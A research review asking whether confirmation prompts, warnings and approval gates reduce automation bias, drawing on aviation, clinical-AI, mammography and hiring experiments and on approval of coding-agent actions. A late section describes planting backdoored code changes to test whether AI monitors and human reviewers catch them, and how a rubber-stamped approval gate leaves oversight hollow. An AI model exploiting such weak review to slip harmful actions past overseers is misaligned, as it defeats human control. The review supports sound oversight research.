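# Do notify-and-confirm interfaces reduce automation bias?

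## What is a notify-and-confirm interface, and what is automation bias?

A notify-and-confirm interface shows a person a warning, a mismatch or a proposed action and requires a response before work continues. Doctors see one when a prescribing system warns of a drug interaction, and programmers see one when a coding agent waits for a "yes" before it runs a command. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system gives no warning, instead of checking the evidence oneself. Designers often add the confirmation step to counter this bias, hoping that people who have to respond will also check the evidence.

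In an experiment from the late 1990s, students often followed an automated aid's instructions without checking them. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes how the students used a joystick in a simple flight simulator to keep a symbol on a moving target. From time to time, the aid displayed a message that a gauge had entered its red zone and that they should press a button. For half of the students, every such message came with the word "Verify". Sometimes the message was wrong, and the gauge, visible on the same screen, was in its normal range. The experimenters had told everyone that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. Even so, the 144 students, working alone or in pairs, followed an average of 3.25 out of six wrong directives, and the word "Verify" made no measurable difference.

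This was a weak version of the idea. Nothing in the simulator made users look at the gauge, and the button press that answered the message also carried out the instruction. Stronger designs exist and may do better. But the case shows the basic problem, which is that an interface can easily get users to respond without getting them to check.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong machine advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

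The standard example of the first is a simulated engine fire. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) used it to compare ways of presenting a cockpit checklist, and Mosier describes the scenario in a later chapter. A two-engine airliner takes off from San Francisco after a report of birds near the end of the runway. The fire handle for the left engine lights up briefly. An "ENGINE FIRE" message appears, and an electronic checklist opens automatically with the steps for a fire in the left engine, including shutting it down. The engine readings, however, show the left engine faltering and then recovering while the right one deteriorates fast. No electronic aid refers to the right engine. A crew that follows the checklist shuts down the better engine and has to fly back on the one that is deteriorating.

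According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 75% of crews with an "auto-sensing" checklist shut down an engine, against 25% of those with a traditional paper checklist. So the comparison group did have a checklist. What it lacked was one that tracked the state of the aircraft on the crew's behalf. (Some retellings simplify the scenario. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe the checklist as naming an engine that was not on fire. In Mosier's version the warning had some basis, and the mistake lay in overlooking the worse damage on the other side.)

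The well-known 75% and 25% figures probably rest on very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes a NASA simulation in which twelve airline crews used one of three checklists: a paper one, an electronic one that ticked off completed items automatically, and an electronic one that required the crew to acknowledge each item manually. If the engine fire was part of the same simulation, as the shared authors and matching designs suggest, each checklist had about four crews, and the percentages mean three crews against one. Neither figure includes the version with manual acknowledgement, which is the closest of the three to a notify-and-confirm interface.

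Skitka's report has firmer numbers from a separate experiment, in which 80 students used the same kind of simulator, half with an automated aid and half with only the instruments. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on another six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | no directives to follow |
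| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The last row matters as much as the others because the aid made people better overall, while creating errors they would rarely have made on their own. This is why few organisations respond to automation bias by removing the automation. A confirmation step is attractive because it seems to offer a way to keep the gain and catch the new errors with little effort.

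The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in the machine doesn't explain these results very well. Professional pilots showed a similar gap between belief and behaviour. On simulated flights, virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, according to Aviation Today. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

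### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

The usual explanation for automation bias is that people save effort. Mosier and colleagues defined the bias in 1998 as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". A competing explanation attributes it mainly to excessive trust in the machine's abilities. Jovchevski and colleagues use this disagreement to distinguish two forms of the bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without consulting readily available evidence that would have contradicted it. In the strong form, the person knows about the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway.

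The distinction affects what a confirmation step could achieve. A prompt that gets someone to look at the gauge could fix the weak form. It would do much less for a person who has already seen the gauge and thinks the computer knows better, and who may well defer to a second message from the same computer too.

On either account, an error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction that no instrument contradicts has made an error but has not shown automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors by people whose workload gave them no reasonable chance to check. Organisations can easily overlook this exclusion when they give one employee hundreds of confirmation prompts a day and then blame the resulting errors on the employee's psychology.

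Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, but people can also make the opposite error, underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice. A prompt that makes people warier of all advice will reduce overreliance and increase underreliance, so a fall in overreliance alone doesn't show better judgement.

### The bias with current AI

Language models give fluent arguments, whereas cockpit aids of the 1990s gave short messages about a handful of gauges. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, gives little support to the idea that trained professionals read an argument more critically than a warning light. In the summer of 2025 the team recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose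 six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the advice, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 73.3% in the group with planted errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the three cases with planted errors was roughly twice as large.

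The control group received good advice, whereas a stricter test of harm would have given it none. Some of the gap may come from the second group missing good advice rather than from harm caused by the errors. The trial shows that physicians with 20 hours of training did not filter out the bad recommendations well enough to match colleagues who received good ones, but not whether they would have done better with no AI. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less here because the researchers chose the errors and measured how physicians responded to them.

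*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) does include an unaided comparison. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. The researchers had deliberately included many cases the AI got wrong, among them 14 cancers it left unmarked and 14 healthy cases in which it marked something.

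For the cancers without a correct mark, median sensitivity (the share of cancers that a reader catches) dropped from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed slightly fewer fixations on these images, 0.44 per second against 0.47. These misses are clear errors of omission, because experienced readers could often find the same cancers unaided but missed them when the software did not mark them.

Readers did better, however, on healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked. Median specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly clear, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram in which six of ten readers saw something suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did when the image had three false AI marks.

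So these readers were fairly good at dismissing false alarms but bad at noticing cancers the AI had missed. The study was small, and the unaided round always came first, so a general reluctance to recall women in the second round could have produced some of both changes. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the authors also acknowledge testing only one vendor's software, on readers with little experience of using AI. The proportion of AI errors was far higher than in routine screening, so the drop estimates what happens when the tool misses a cancer, not how often that happens.

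Radiologists do sometimes follow wrong positive advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the system's credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%, compared with about 80% for both groups when the suggestions were right. The two studies may differ partly because a suggested category is a complete answer, whereas a mark on an image only shows the reader where to look, but any comparison is rough because the prompt rate and error rate differ so much.

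The omission errors show a limit of most notify-and-confirm designs. If the software flags nothing, the person gets no prompt when one would be most useful. The design can help in these cases only if it also asks the person to confirm "no finding", or if a second source of judgement can raise the alarm.

### From a passive notice to a hard stop

Notify-and-confirm interfaces vary considerably in how much they require of a person before the next step, and the table orders the main designs by this requirement. A passive notice requires no response, so it strictly falls outside the definition, but it is a useful baseline.

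| Design | What the person must do to go on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing | A line below a chat window stating that the AI can make mistakes |
| General warning, acknowledged once | Click once, usually before first use | A screen about the AI's limits that a new user accepts |
| Alert acknowledged case by case | Click each time an alert appears | A drug-interaction alert with an "OK" button |
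| Approval gate | Approve the machine's action, which otherwise does not run | A coding agent that waits before it deletes files |
| Required reason | Type a reason or pick one from a list | A prescribing system that accepts no dismissal without a reason |
| Hard stop | Something beyond a click, such as changing the order or getting a colleague's consent | A prescription that stays blocked until a pharmacist releases it |

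The table orders the designs by how much they obstruct the user, and a design further down need not work better. A person can dismiss an alert, meaning go on despite it, by typing "n/a" into the reason box almost as thoughtlessly as by clicking "OK". The designs can also be combined. An approval gate can require a reason, and any of the alerts can include a general caution or point out a specific mismatch, such as a difference between the doctor's diagnosis and the AI's.

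The approval gate is the hardest to place in the ranking, because approving may take only a single keystroke. Its strength is that the machine does nothing by default until the person approves. A well-known scale of automation defines this default more precisely. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, distinguished ten ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. In the wording that later researchers mostly use, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead, and from level 7 upwards it acts first and informs the person afterwards, if at all.

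An approval gate is at level 5. The electronic engine-fire checklist was at level 4 because the pilots still had to shut down the engine themselves. The diagnostic advice in the trial by Qazi and colleagues was also at level 4.

### Advice and approval

One level on the scale separates advice from approval, but the confirmation step does a different job in each.

When a system only gives advice, a person still makes the decision. A physician, for example, has to write down a diagnosis whether or not a prompt to reconsider it appears. The prompt can lead the physician to judge more carefully, and if it doesn't, it wastes a click and causes some irritation. The natural test is to compare the same kind of people with and without the prompt.

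At an approval gate, the prompt is the only human check. If the person approves by reflex, the action runs just as it would have without the gate, except that it is now recorded as approved by a human. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the person rejects two of the ten. This is an improvement over having no gate. But the organisation probably believes that a human is deciding on every action, and by that standard the gate failed in eight of the ten harmful cases. Both assessments are correct, and disputes over whether "human in the loop" works often arise because people are making different comparisons.

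An approver may also be in a worse position to judge than a physician who reads the case before or alongside the advice. The approver often starts from the machine's proposal and learns about the situation mainly through the machine's summary, so finding contrary evidence takes extra work. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who concluded that automation bias tends to grow when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the person's analysis. An approval gate nearly always presents a specific action.

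The number of approvals on record is very little help in judging how well an approval gate works. The useful measures are the catch rate, which is the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that the person rejects, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of good proposals that the person rejects. Both are needed because a person who rejected everything would catch every bad action but also block every good one.

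## How can a real check be told from a rubber stamp?

A rubber stamp is an approval given without a check that could have led to rejection. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are rubber-stamping, because a careful person will also approve nearly everything if the machine is nearly always right.

Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the catch rate and f the false rejection rate. The approvals consist of the good recommendations that the person doesn't reject by mistake and the bad ones that the person misses:

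approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − h)

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects exactly those 30, while a careless reviewer who rejects 30 at random catches about one wrong recommendation.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 30 | Good recommendations rejected, out of 970 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 97% |
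| Middling | 15 | 15 | 97% |
| Careless | about 1 | about 29 | 97% |

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve more than 90% of its requests, but that rate doesn't show whether they are checking the requests.

An approval rate can show that a reviewer is missing most errors if the share of wrong recommendations is known. If 3% of recommendations are wrong and a reviewer approves 99.9% of all recommendations, the reviewer rejects one in 1,000 and catches at most one error in 30. But an organisation that knows what share is wrong has usually found the errors some other way.

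Speed and confidence are also weak evidence that a check is real. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested a new interface for reviewing the work of AI agents in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### More suspicious or more discerning?

A prompt can lead people to catch more AI errors just by making them reject more outputs, including correct ones. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, separates this effect from a better ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it to study how well people detect AI errors.

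The theory describes a reviewer with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the person tells wrong recommendations from right ones:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who rejects good and bad advice equally often has a d′ of 0. The other number, the criterion, is the person's general readiness to reject, calculated as −½[z(h) + z(f)]. A lower value means a greater readiness. (Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, researchers adjust such rates slightly before using the formulas.)

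Suppose a warning raises the catch rate from 60% to 75% but also raises the false rejection rate from 20% to 33%. Sensitivity (d′) barely changes, from 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 to 0.67 + 0.44 = 1.11, while the criterion drops from 0.29 to −0.12. This means people have become more willing to reject outputs in general, but hardly any better at telling errors from correct outputs. If the false rejection rate had stayed at 20%, d′ would have risen to about 1.5.

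Real data can also make people look more vigilant than they are. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People rejected 80% of the wrong advice that contradicted their own judgement, but they also rejected 66% of the correct advice that contradicted it. They mostly kept their own opinion whether the advice was right or wrong, and the averages give a d′ of only about 0.4.

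More suspicion can still help. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) treats overreliance as too lenient a criterion for accepting advice. The right criterion depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting bad advice wastes ten hours and rejecting good advice wastes ten minutes, a person should reject any advice with more than about a 1.6% chance of being wrong. A warning might therefore help someone who has been approving nearly everything, even if their d′ doesn't improve.

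### What a prompt is worth

Whether a prompt is worthwhile depends on how results with it compare with results on the same task without it:

value = (extra errors caught × cost of an error) − (extra good advice rejected × cost of losing it) − time spent on the prompts

If the warning from the example above were applied to 1,000 recommendations, 30 of them wrong, people would on average catch 22.5 errors instead of 18 and reject 320 good recommendations instead of 194. They would lose 28 good recommendations for each extra error they caught. If each lost recommendation wastes ten minutes and each prompt takes five seconds, the warning adds about 22 hours of work. It therefore saves time only if a missed error wastes more than about five hours. If only three of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, that threshold would rise to about 51 hours, because the warning would add nearly as much work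 but catch only a tenth as many extra errors.

An approval gate is judged against a machine that acts unchecked, so every error the gate catches counts as a gain and every good action it blocks counts as a loss.

A similar calculation shows when a thorough check is worth the reviewer's time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer looked for a wrong figure in financial drafts. Each lookup took three minutes, a full check took nine lookups, and a missed error meant ten hours lost. Checking every line therefore saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. With an error rate of 3%, a full check would take 27 minutes to save an expected 18.

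But a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, because the reviewer was fairly good at choosing where to look. Even at the 3% error rate, those three minutes of work would save an expected six. The reviewer was a language model, but the same arithmetic applies to a person. Someone who skips the full check may be making a sensible choice given the time it takes, and a prompt that adds a click without making the check quicker gives that person little reason to change.

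### Counting changes of mind

Many experiments report how often people agree with the AI, which has much the same flaw as the approval rate. A person may agree because of the advice or because they had already reached the same answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found a mix of measures, some of which don't show whether relying on the AI was right. The more informative ones combine the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision.

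| Measure | What it captures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of final decisions that match the AI's advice | Includes cases where the person already agreed |
| Switch rate | Share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer | Counts good and bad switches alike |
| Relative self-reliance | When the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, how often the person stays right | Needs a first judgement |
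| Relative AI reliance | When the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, how often the person switches | Needs a first judgement |
| Weight of advice | How far a numerical estimate moves towards the AI's, where 0 is no movement and 1 is full adoption | Doesn't show whether the movement helped |

The most direct way to measure automation bias is to count the correct first judgements that people reverse after wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's predictions on screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

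In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements (7%), someone who had been right followed the AI to the wrong side of the threshold. In another 29, the AI's advice corrected a mistake. Even so, estimates were closer to the true percentage on average with the AI's help, so whether the tool looks useful depends partly on the measure chosen.

The denominator of the 7% figure includes all the cases where this kind of error could not occur, because the AI was right or the person had started out wrong. The rate must be higher among the cases where it could occur. However, people's estimates vary from one sitting to the next, and no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the advice.

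Some other studies of professionals on familiar tasks also find fairly weak bias. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues reanalysed four medical experiments with 330 clinicians in total. Clinicians whose first judgement was correct usually kept it when the AI's advice was wrong, even though final decisions matched the advice 71% to 81% of the time overall. The odds of giving in to the wrong advice were between 0.02 and 0.30 times the odds of resisting it. In one of the experiments, 12 radiologists read knee scans, and their main problem was underreliance. They were far more likely to stick to a wrong first answer than to accept a correction.

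In all four experiments, clinicians gave their own answer before seeing the advice, as participants did in 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis. Researchers need that answer to calculate most of the measures in the table, but asking for it also makes people examine the case first, which many real interfaces don't do. A reader who has already found a cancer is unlikely to forget it because the software left it unmarked, while one who starts with the software's marks may never find it. This may partly explain why the bias looks so much milder here than in the breast-screening experiment by Taib and colleagues, where readers often missed unmarked cancers.

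Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that studies report contradictory results on automation bias, even among experts in their own field. They suspect the contradictions come from vague task descriptions, a lack of realistic context and too little testing with the intended users.

### What a convincing study needs

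A study that could show whether a confirmation prompt works would have:

- Seeded errors, meaning known errors placed among the real cases, because nobody can calculate a catch rate without knowing which recommendations were wrong.
- Correct recommendations as well, to show how much good advice people reject.
- A control group that does the same task without the prompt, ideally with random assignment.
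- Errors about as rare as in real work, since people detect fewer targets when targets are rare, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains.
- Many repetitions, because a prompt that gets a person's attention on the first day may not do so after several hundred appearances.
- People who do the job, working on tasks like their own.

The last requirement alone excludes much of the literature. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises controlled studies of oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks.

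It is also hard to get precise results when errors are rare. By a standard sample-size calculation, a study needs about 150 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share that people catch. If 3% of recommendations are wrong, each group has to judge about 5,000 recommendations, and probably more, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. Researchers usually avoid this problem by making errors much more common than they are in practice. Qazi and colleagues, for example, planted errors in half of the cases shown to one group of physicians. Frequent errors make effects easier to detect, but they also make the results harder to apply to a job in which the machine is almost always right.

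The expense is a problem for regulators too. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources.

Organisations can partly solve this problem by planting errors in everyday work, where people already make thousands of decisions. Real bombs and guns are extremely rare in luggage, so airport screening systems project stored images of them onto some X-ray pictures. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), many countries require this practice, which is also used to identify officers who miss too many threats. However, screeners saw visual artifacts in 24% of a sample of these images. If people can tell that an error was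 planted, the test will overstate how many real errors they catch.

Two recent proposals would apply the method to AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mixing known bad outputs into the requests that people are asked to approve, and recording how many they catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and reporting the share that both AI monitors and human staff miss. That share is useful for judging the whole safety system, but it could be low even if the human reviewers approved everything, as long as the AI monitors caught the flaws. To judge the human check, an organisation would have to count how many flaws reached a person and how many of those the person rejected.

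## Does a general warning that the AI can be wrong change what people do?

In experiments, general warnings about an AI system as a whole have had small and inconsistent effects on people's decisions. They probably help most when people can easily see for themselves that the AI is wrong. These warnings take almost no effort to add, whether they appear beside every answer or once at the start for people to click past.

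### A notice beside ChatGPT's advice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the familiar chatbot notice in a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students and found no protective effect. Each student read three short cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw an argument, supposedly from ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had not chosen, and could change their answer. In one group, the argument came with a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

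Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The estimate is too imprecise to show that warnings fail.

The trial also provides little evidence about catching errors, because the cases were designed to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The students were also hard to persuade to begin with, with an average weight of advice of 0.15, half the average in earlier experiments on advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility with these students was already so low that a caution could hardly reduce it further, which is plausible, although the trial didn't test it. The only hint of an effect was that, among students who kept their diagnosis,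 60% of those with the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, against 51% of those without it (p = 0.059).

### Warnings before an easy visual task

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, had more encouraging results. Participants played clinicians who sorted tissue images as "positive" or "negative" for an invented disease, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI displayed its recommendation above each image. It was wrong on ten of the 60 images, all of which had one particular 60-to-40 mix of colours. Participants then sorted another 25 images without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its systematic mistake.

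The warnings appeared once, before the task. In the first experiment, 175 university students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 people recruited online read that diagnostic AI can help reduce human error. About half of them also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help.

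| Experiment and message | Mistakes on the images the AI got wrong, AI on | Mistakes on the same kind of image, AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

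The second experiment is the best evidence for a general warning. The catch rate was about 70% without the warning and 83% with it. On the mirror-image samples, where the colours were just as closely balanced but the AI was right, both groups rejected its advice about 6% of the time. The warning therefore raised d′ from roughly 2.1 to 2.5, which means the warned participants were better at telling good advice from bad and not just more suspicious.

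In the third experiment, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. The difference between 32% and 35% was not significant, and both figures were far above the 4% for people who worked alone. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people after the AI was off, because the unwarned group then differed significantly from the people who had never had the AI and the warned group did not. But showing an effect of the warning requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups with each other, and that difference was not significant.

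Not knowing that the AI could be wrong doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned participants with AI support said they had noticed errors, and those who did put the error rate at about 19% on average, close to the true 17%. The unwarned group still followed more than a third of the wrong recommendations. A general warning would mostly have given them information they soon discovered anyway.

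### Does a more specific warning work better?

The difference between a vague warning that the AI "can make mistakes" and a specific error rate doesn't seem to explain the conflict between the two studies. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, the "20% wrong" message reduced mistakes by 16 percentage points compared with no information, and the general warning in the second experiment reduced them by about 13 points without giving a number. An identically worded warning reduced mistakes by only 3 points in the third experiment, so specificity can't explain the difference between those two results.

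The first experiment also doesn't settle whether framing matters. "80% correct" and "20% wrong" give the same information, and the difference between the groups given these two descriptions was far from significant. The only significant difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no information, and it appeared only in the second half of the images with AI support. There is little evidence for Vicente and Matute's recommendation that developers highlight the error rate instead of the accuracy, though it may well be good advice.

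Chance could explain much of the difference between the second and third experiments, because each had at most 100 people per group and individual results varied widely. Simply pooling the two gives an error rate of about 24% with the general warning and 32% without it. If those rates are close to the truth, the warning prevents roughly a quarter of the errors.

As for the trial by Kıyak and colleagues, several other differences look more important than the wording:

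- The medical students committed themselves to a diagnosis before they saw any advice. In the tissue experiments the image and the recommendation appeared together, so people could adopt the AI's answer without forming their own.
- The tissue task had an easy independent check, which was to look at the colours. In the ambiguous medical cases, a student who took the notice seriously had no way to find out which diagnosis was right.
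- The students rarely switched even without the notice, which left less for it to prevent.

The most useful point for designers is probably that a reminder that the AI can be wrong makes people rely more on their own judgement, which helps only if that judgement is good. People in the tissue task were almost perfect without help. Few organisations would buy an AI for a task like that, although some do use AI on easy tasks to get through more cases. Even with an easy check available, people in the third experiment ignored it about a third of the time when the AI was wrong.

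Both tissue experiments with the general warning took about 14 minutes, so they can't show whether a warning still affects someone who has seen it every working day for a year.

### More checking, but no better decisions

Most experiments on warnings record only the final decision, so they can't distinguish people who didn't check from people who checked and missed the error. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) also recorded the checking. They compared written instructions, and nobody had to tick a box. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to pick five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated everyone's suitability. The researchers planted three errors per job. Two applicants were rated too high although they lacked an essential requirement, and one was rated too low because the software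 didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read how the AI calculated its ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. Another group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were "responsible for the selection decision", and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning.

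The information about errors increased some kinds of checking. For the first job, participants who had read it opened an average of 15 detailed profile pages, compared with 8 in the control group. For the second, they spent 32 seconds on transcripts of applicants' chatbot conversations, compared with 15. Most other measures of time, clicks and pages showed no significant difference.

The statement of responsibility had no significant effect on any of the measures. Yet people who read it agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (an average of 3.5 on a five-point scale, against 2.6 in the control group). An organisation that surveyed its staff after adding such a notice might conclude that it worked, even if the usage logs showed no change in use.

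| Group | Right applicants chosen for the first job, out of 5 | Right applicants chosen for the second job, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic description only | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Information about system errors | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Statement of responsibility | 4.16 | 4.19 |

Decisions did not improve significantly in either group. One reason is that the control group already did well, which left little room for improvement. Another may be that some of the extra effort went to the chatbot transcripts, which contained answers to a personality questionnaire and could not reveal the planted errors. People who had read about system errors nevertheless rated their own decisions higher, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7 in the control group.

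Participants who opened more of the detailed pages chose better applicants, with a correlation of up to 0.49. This doesn't show that getting people to open more pages would improve their choices, because careful people may both open more pages and judge better. In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024) also used a hiring dashboard and found that people who searched more intensively chose better. Neither a reminder of responsibility nor an explanation of the AI's shortcomings changed the relationship between how evenly people searched and how well they chose.

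### From scepticism to verification

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026) is a review of chatbots and similar tools that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. It separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification (comparing the answer with another source) and reliance (letting the answer affect the decision). Each can occur without the others, so separating them helps show where warnings fail. Someone may doubt an answer but not check it, or check it and still miss the error.

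Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings, which are mainly meant to make people more sceptical, have the weakest and most mixed effects in the research they reviewed. They describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims that an AI had written. In another, Bo and colleagues gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic questions and numerical estimates. A permanent disclaimer and two other interventions each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the model. Some participants became more confident after relying on it badly.

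Few studies have examined the steps between a warning and a decision. All 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance. Six also examined verification and two examined scepticism, but none examined both. If a warning has no effect in one of these studies, we usually can't tell whether people never became sceptical, became sceptical but didn't check, or checked badly.

In *But it sounded confident*, a survey published after the review, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers to medical questions and asked whether they would seek a second opinion. Seven of the answers had a disclaimer, and the disclaimers had mixed effects on what people said they would do. This is weak evidence in either direction, because the disclaimers differed in wording, the answers differed in other ways too, and people often don't do what they say they would.

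Lawyers are a more practical example, since they have strong professional reasons to check their sources. Blanchard and colleagues report that by mid-May 2026, a public database had catalogued 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving material that an AI had made up. Nobody knows how many fabrications lawyers caught before filing, so we can't calculate a catch rate. But the cases show that many people with strong reasons to verify did so badly or not at all.

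Warnings can also make people too sceptical. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias. Information about where a system tends to fail looks more promising than a general warning. In a 2023 study described in the review, such information improved both error detection and appropriate reliance in three domains, probably because it helped people decide which answers to check. A cue attached to a single recommendation narrows down what to check even further, but it raises different problems.

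### Teaching people about automation bias

Explaining the bias to people has worked better than telling them to verify. The evidence comes from the flight-simulator experiment in which the word "Verify" made no difference, later published as a journal article, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000). The experiment also compared three kinds of instruction. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and a second group that they must. They gave a third group the same order to check, but also explained that people tend to rely too much on automation, what two kinds of error this causes and how to prevent them.

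According to Skitka's report to NASA, the first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives. The group told to verify followed 3.31, which was not reliably fewer. The group given the explanation followed about a third fewer than the first group, but that was still 2.59 of the six, or 43%.

The explanation did not reduce errors of omission. A likely reason is that a directive can remind people of what they have learned, but nothing reminds them when the aid misses an event. To catch the event, they would have to keep scanning the gauges while also tracking a moving target.

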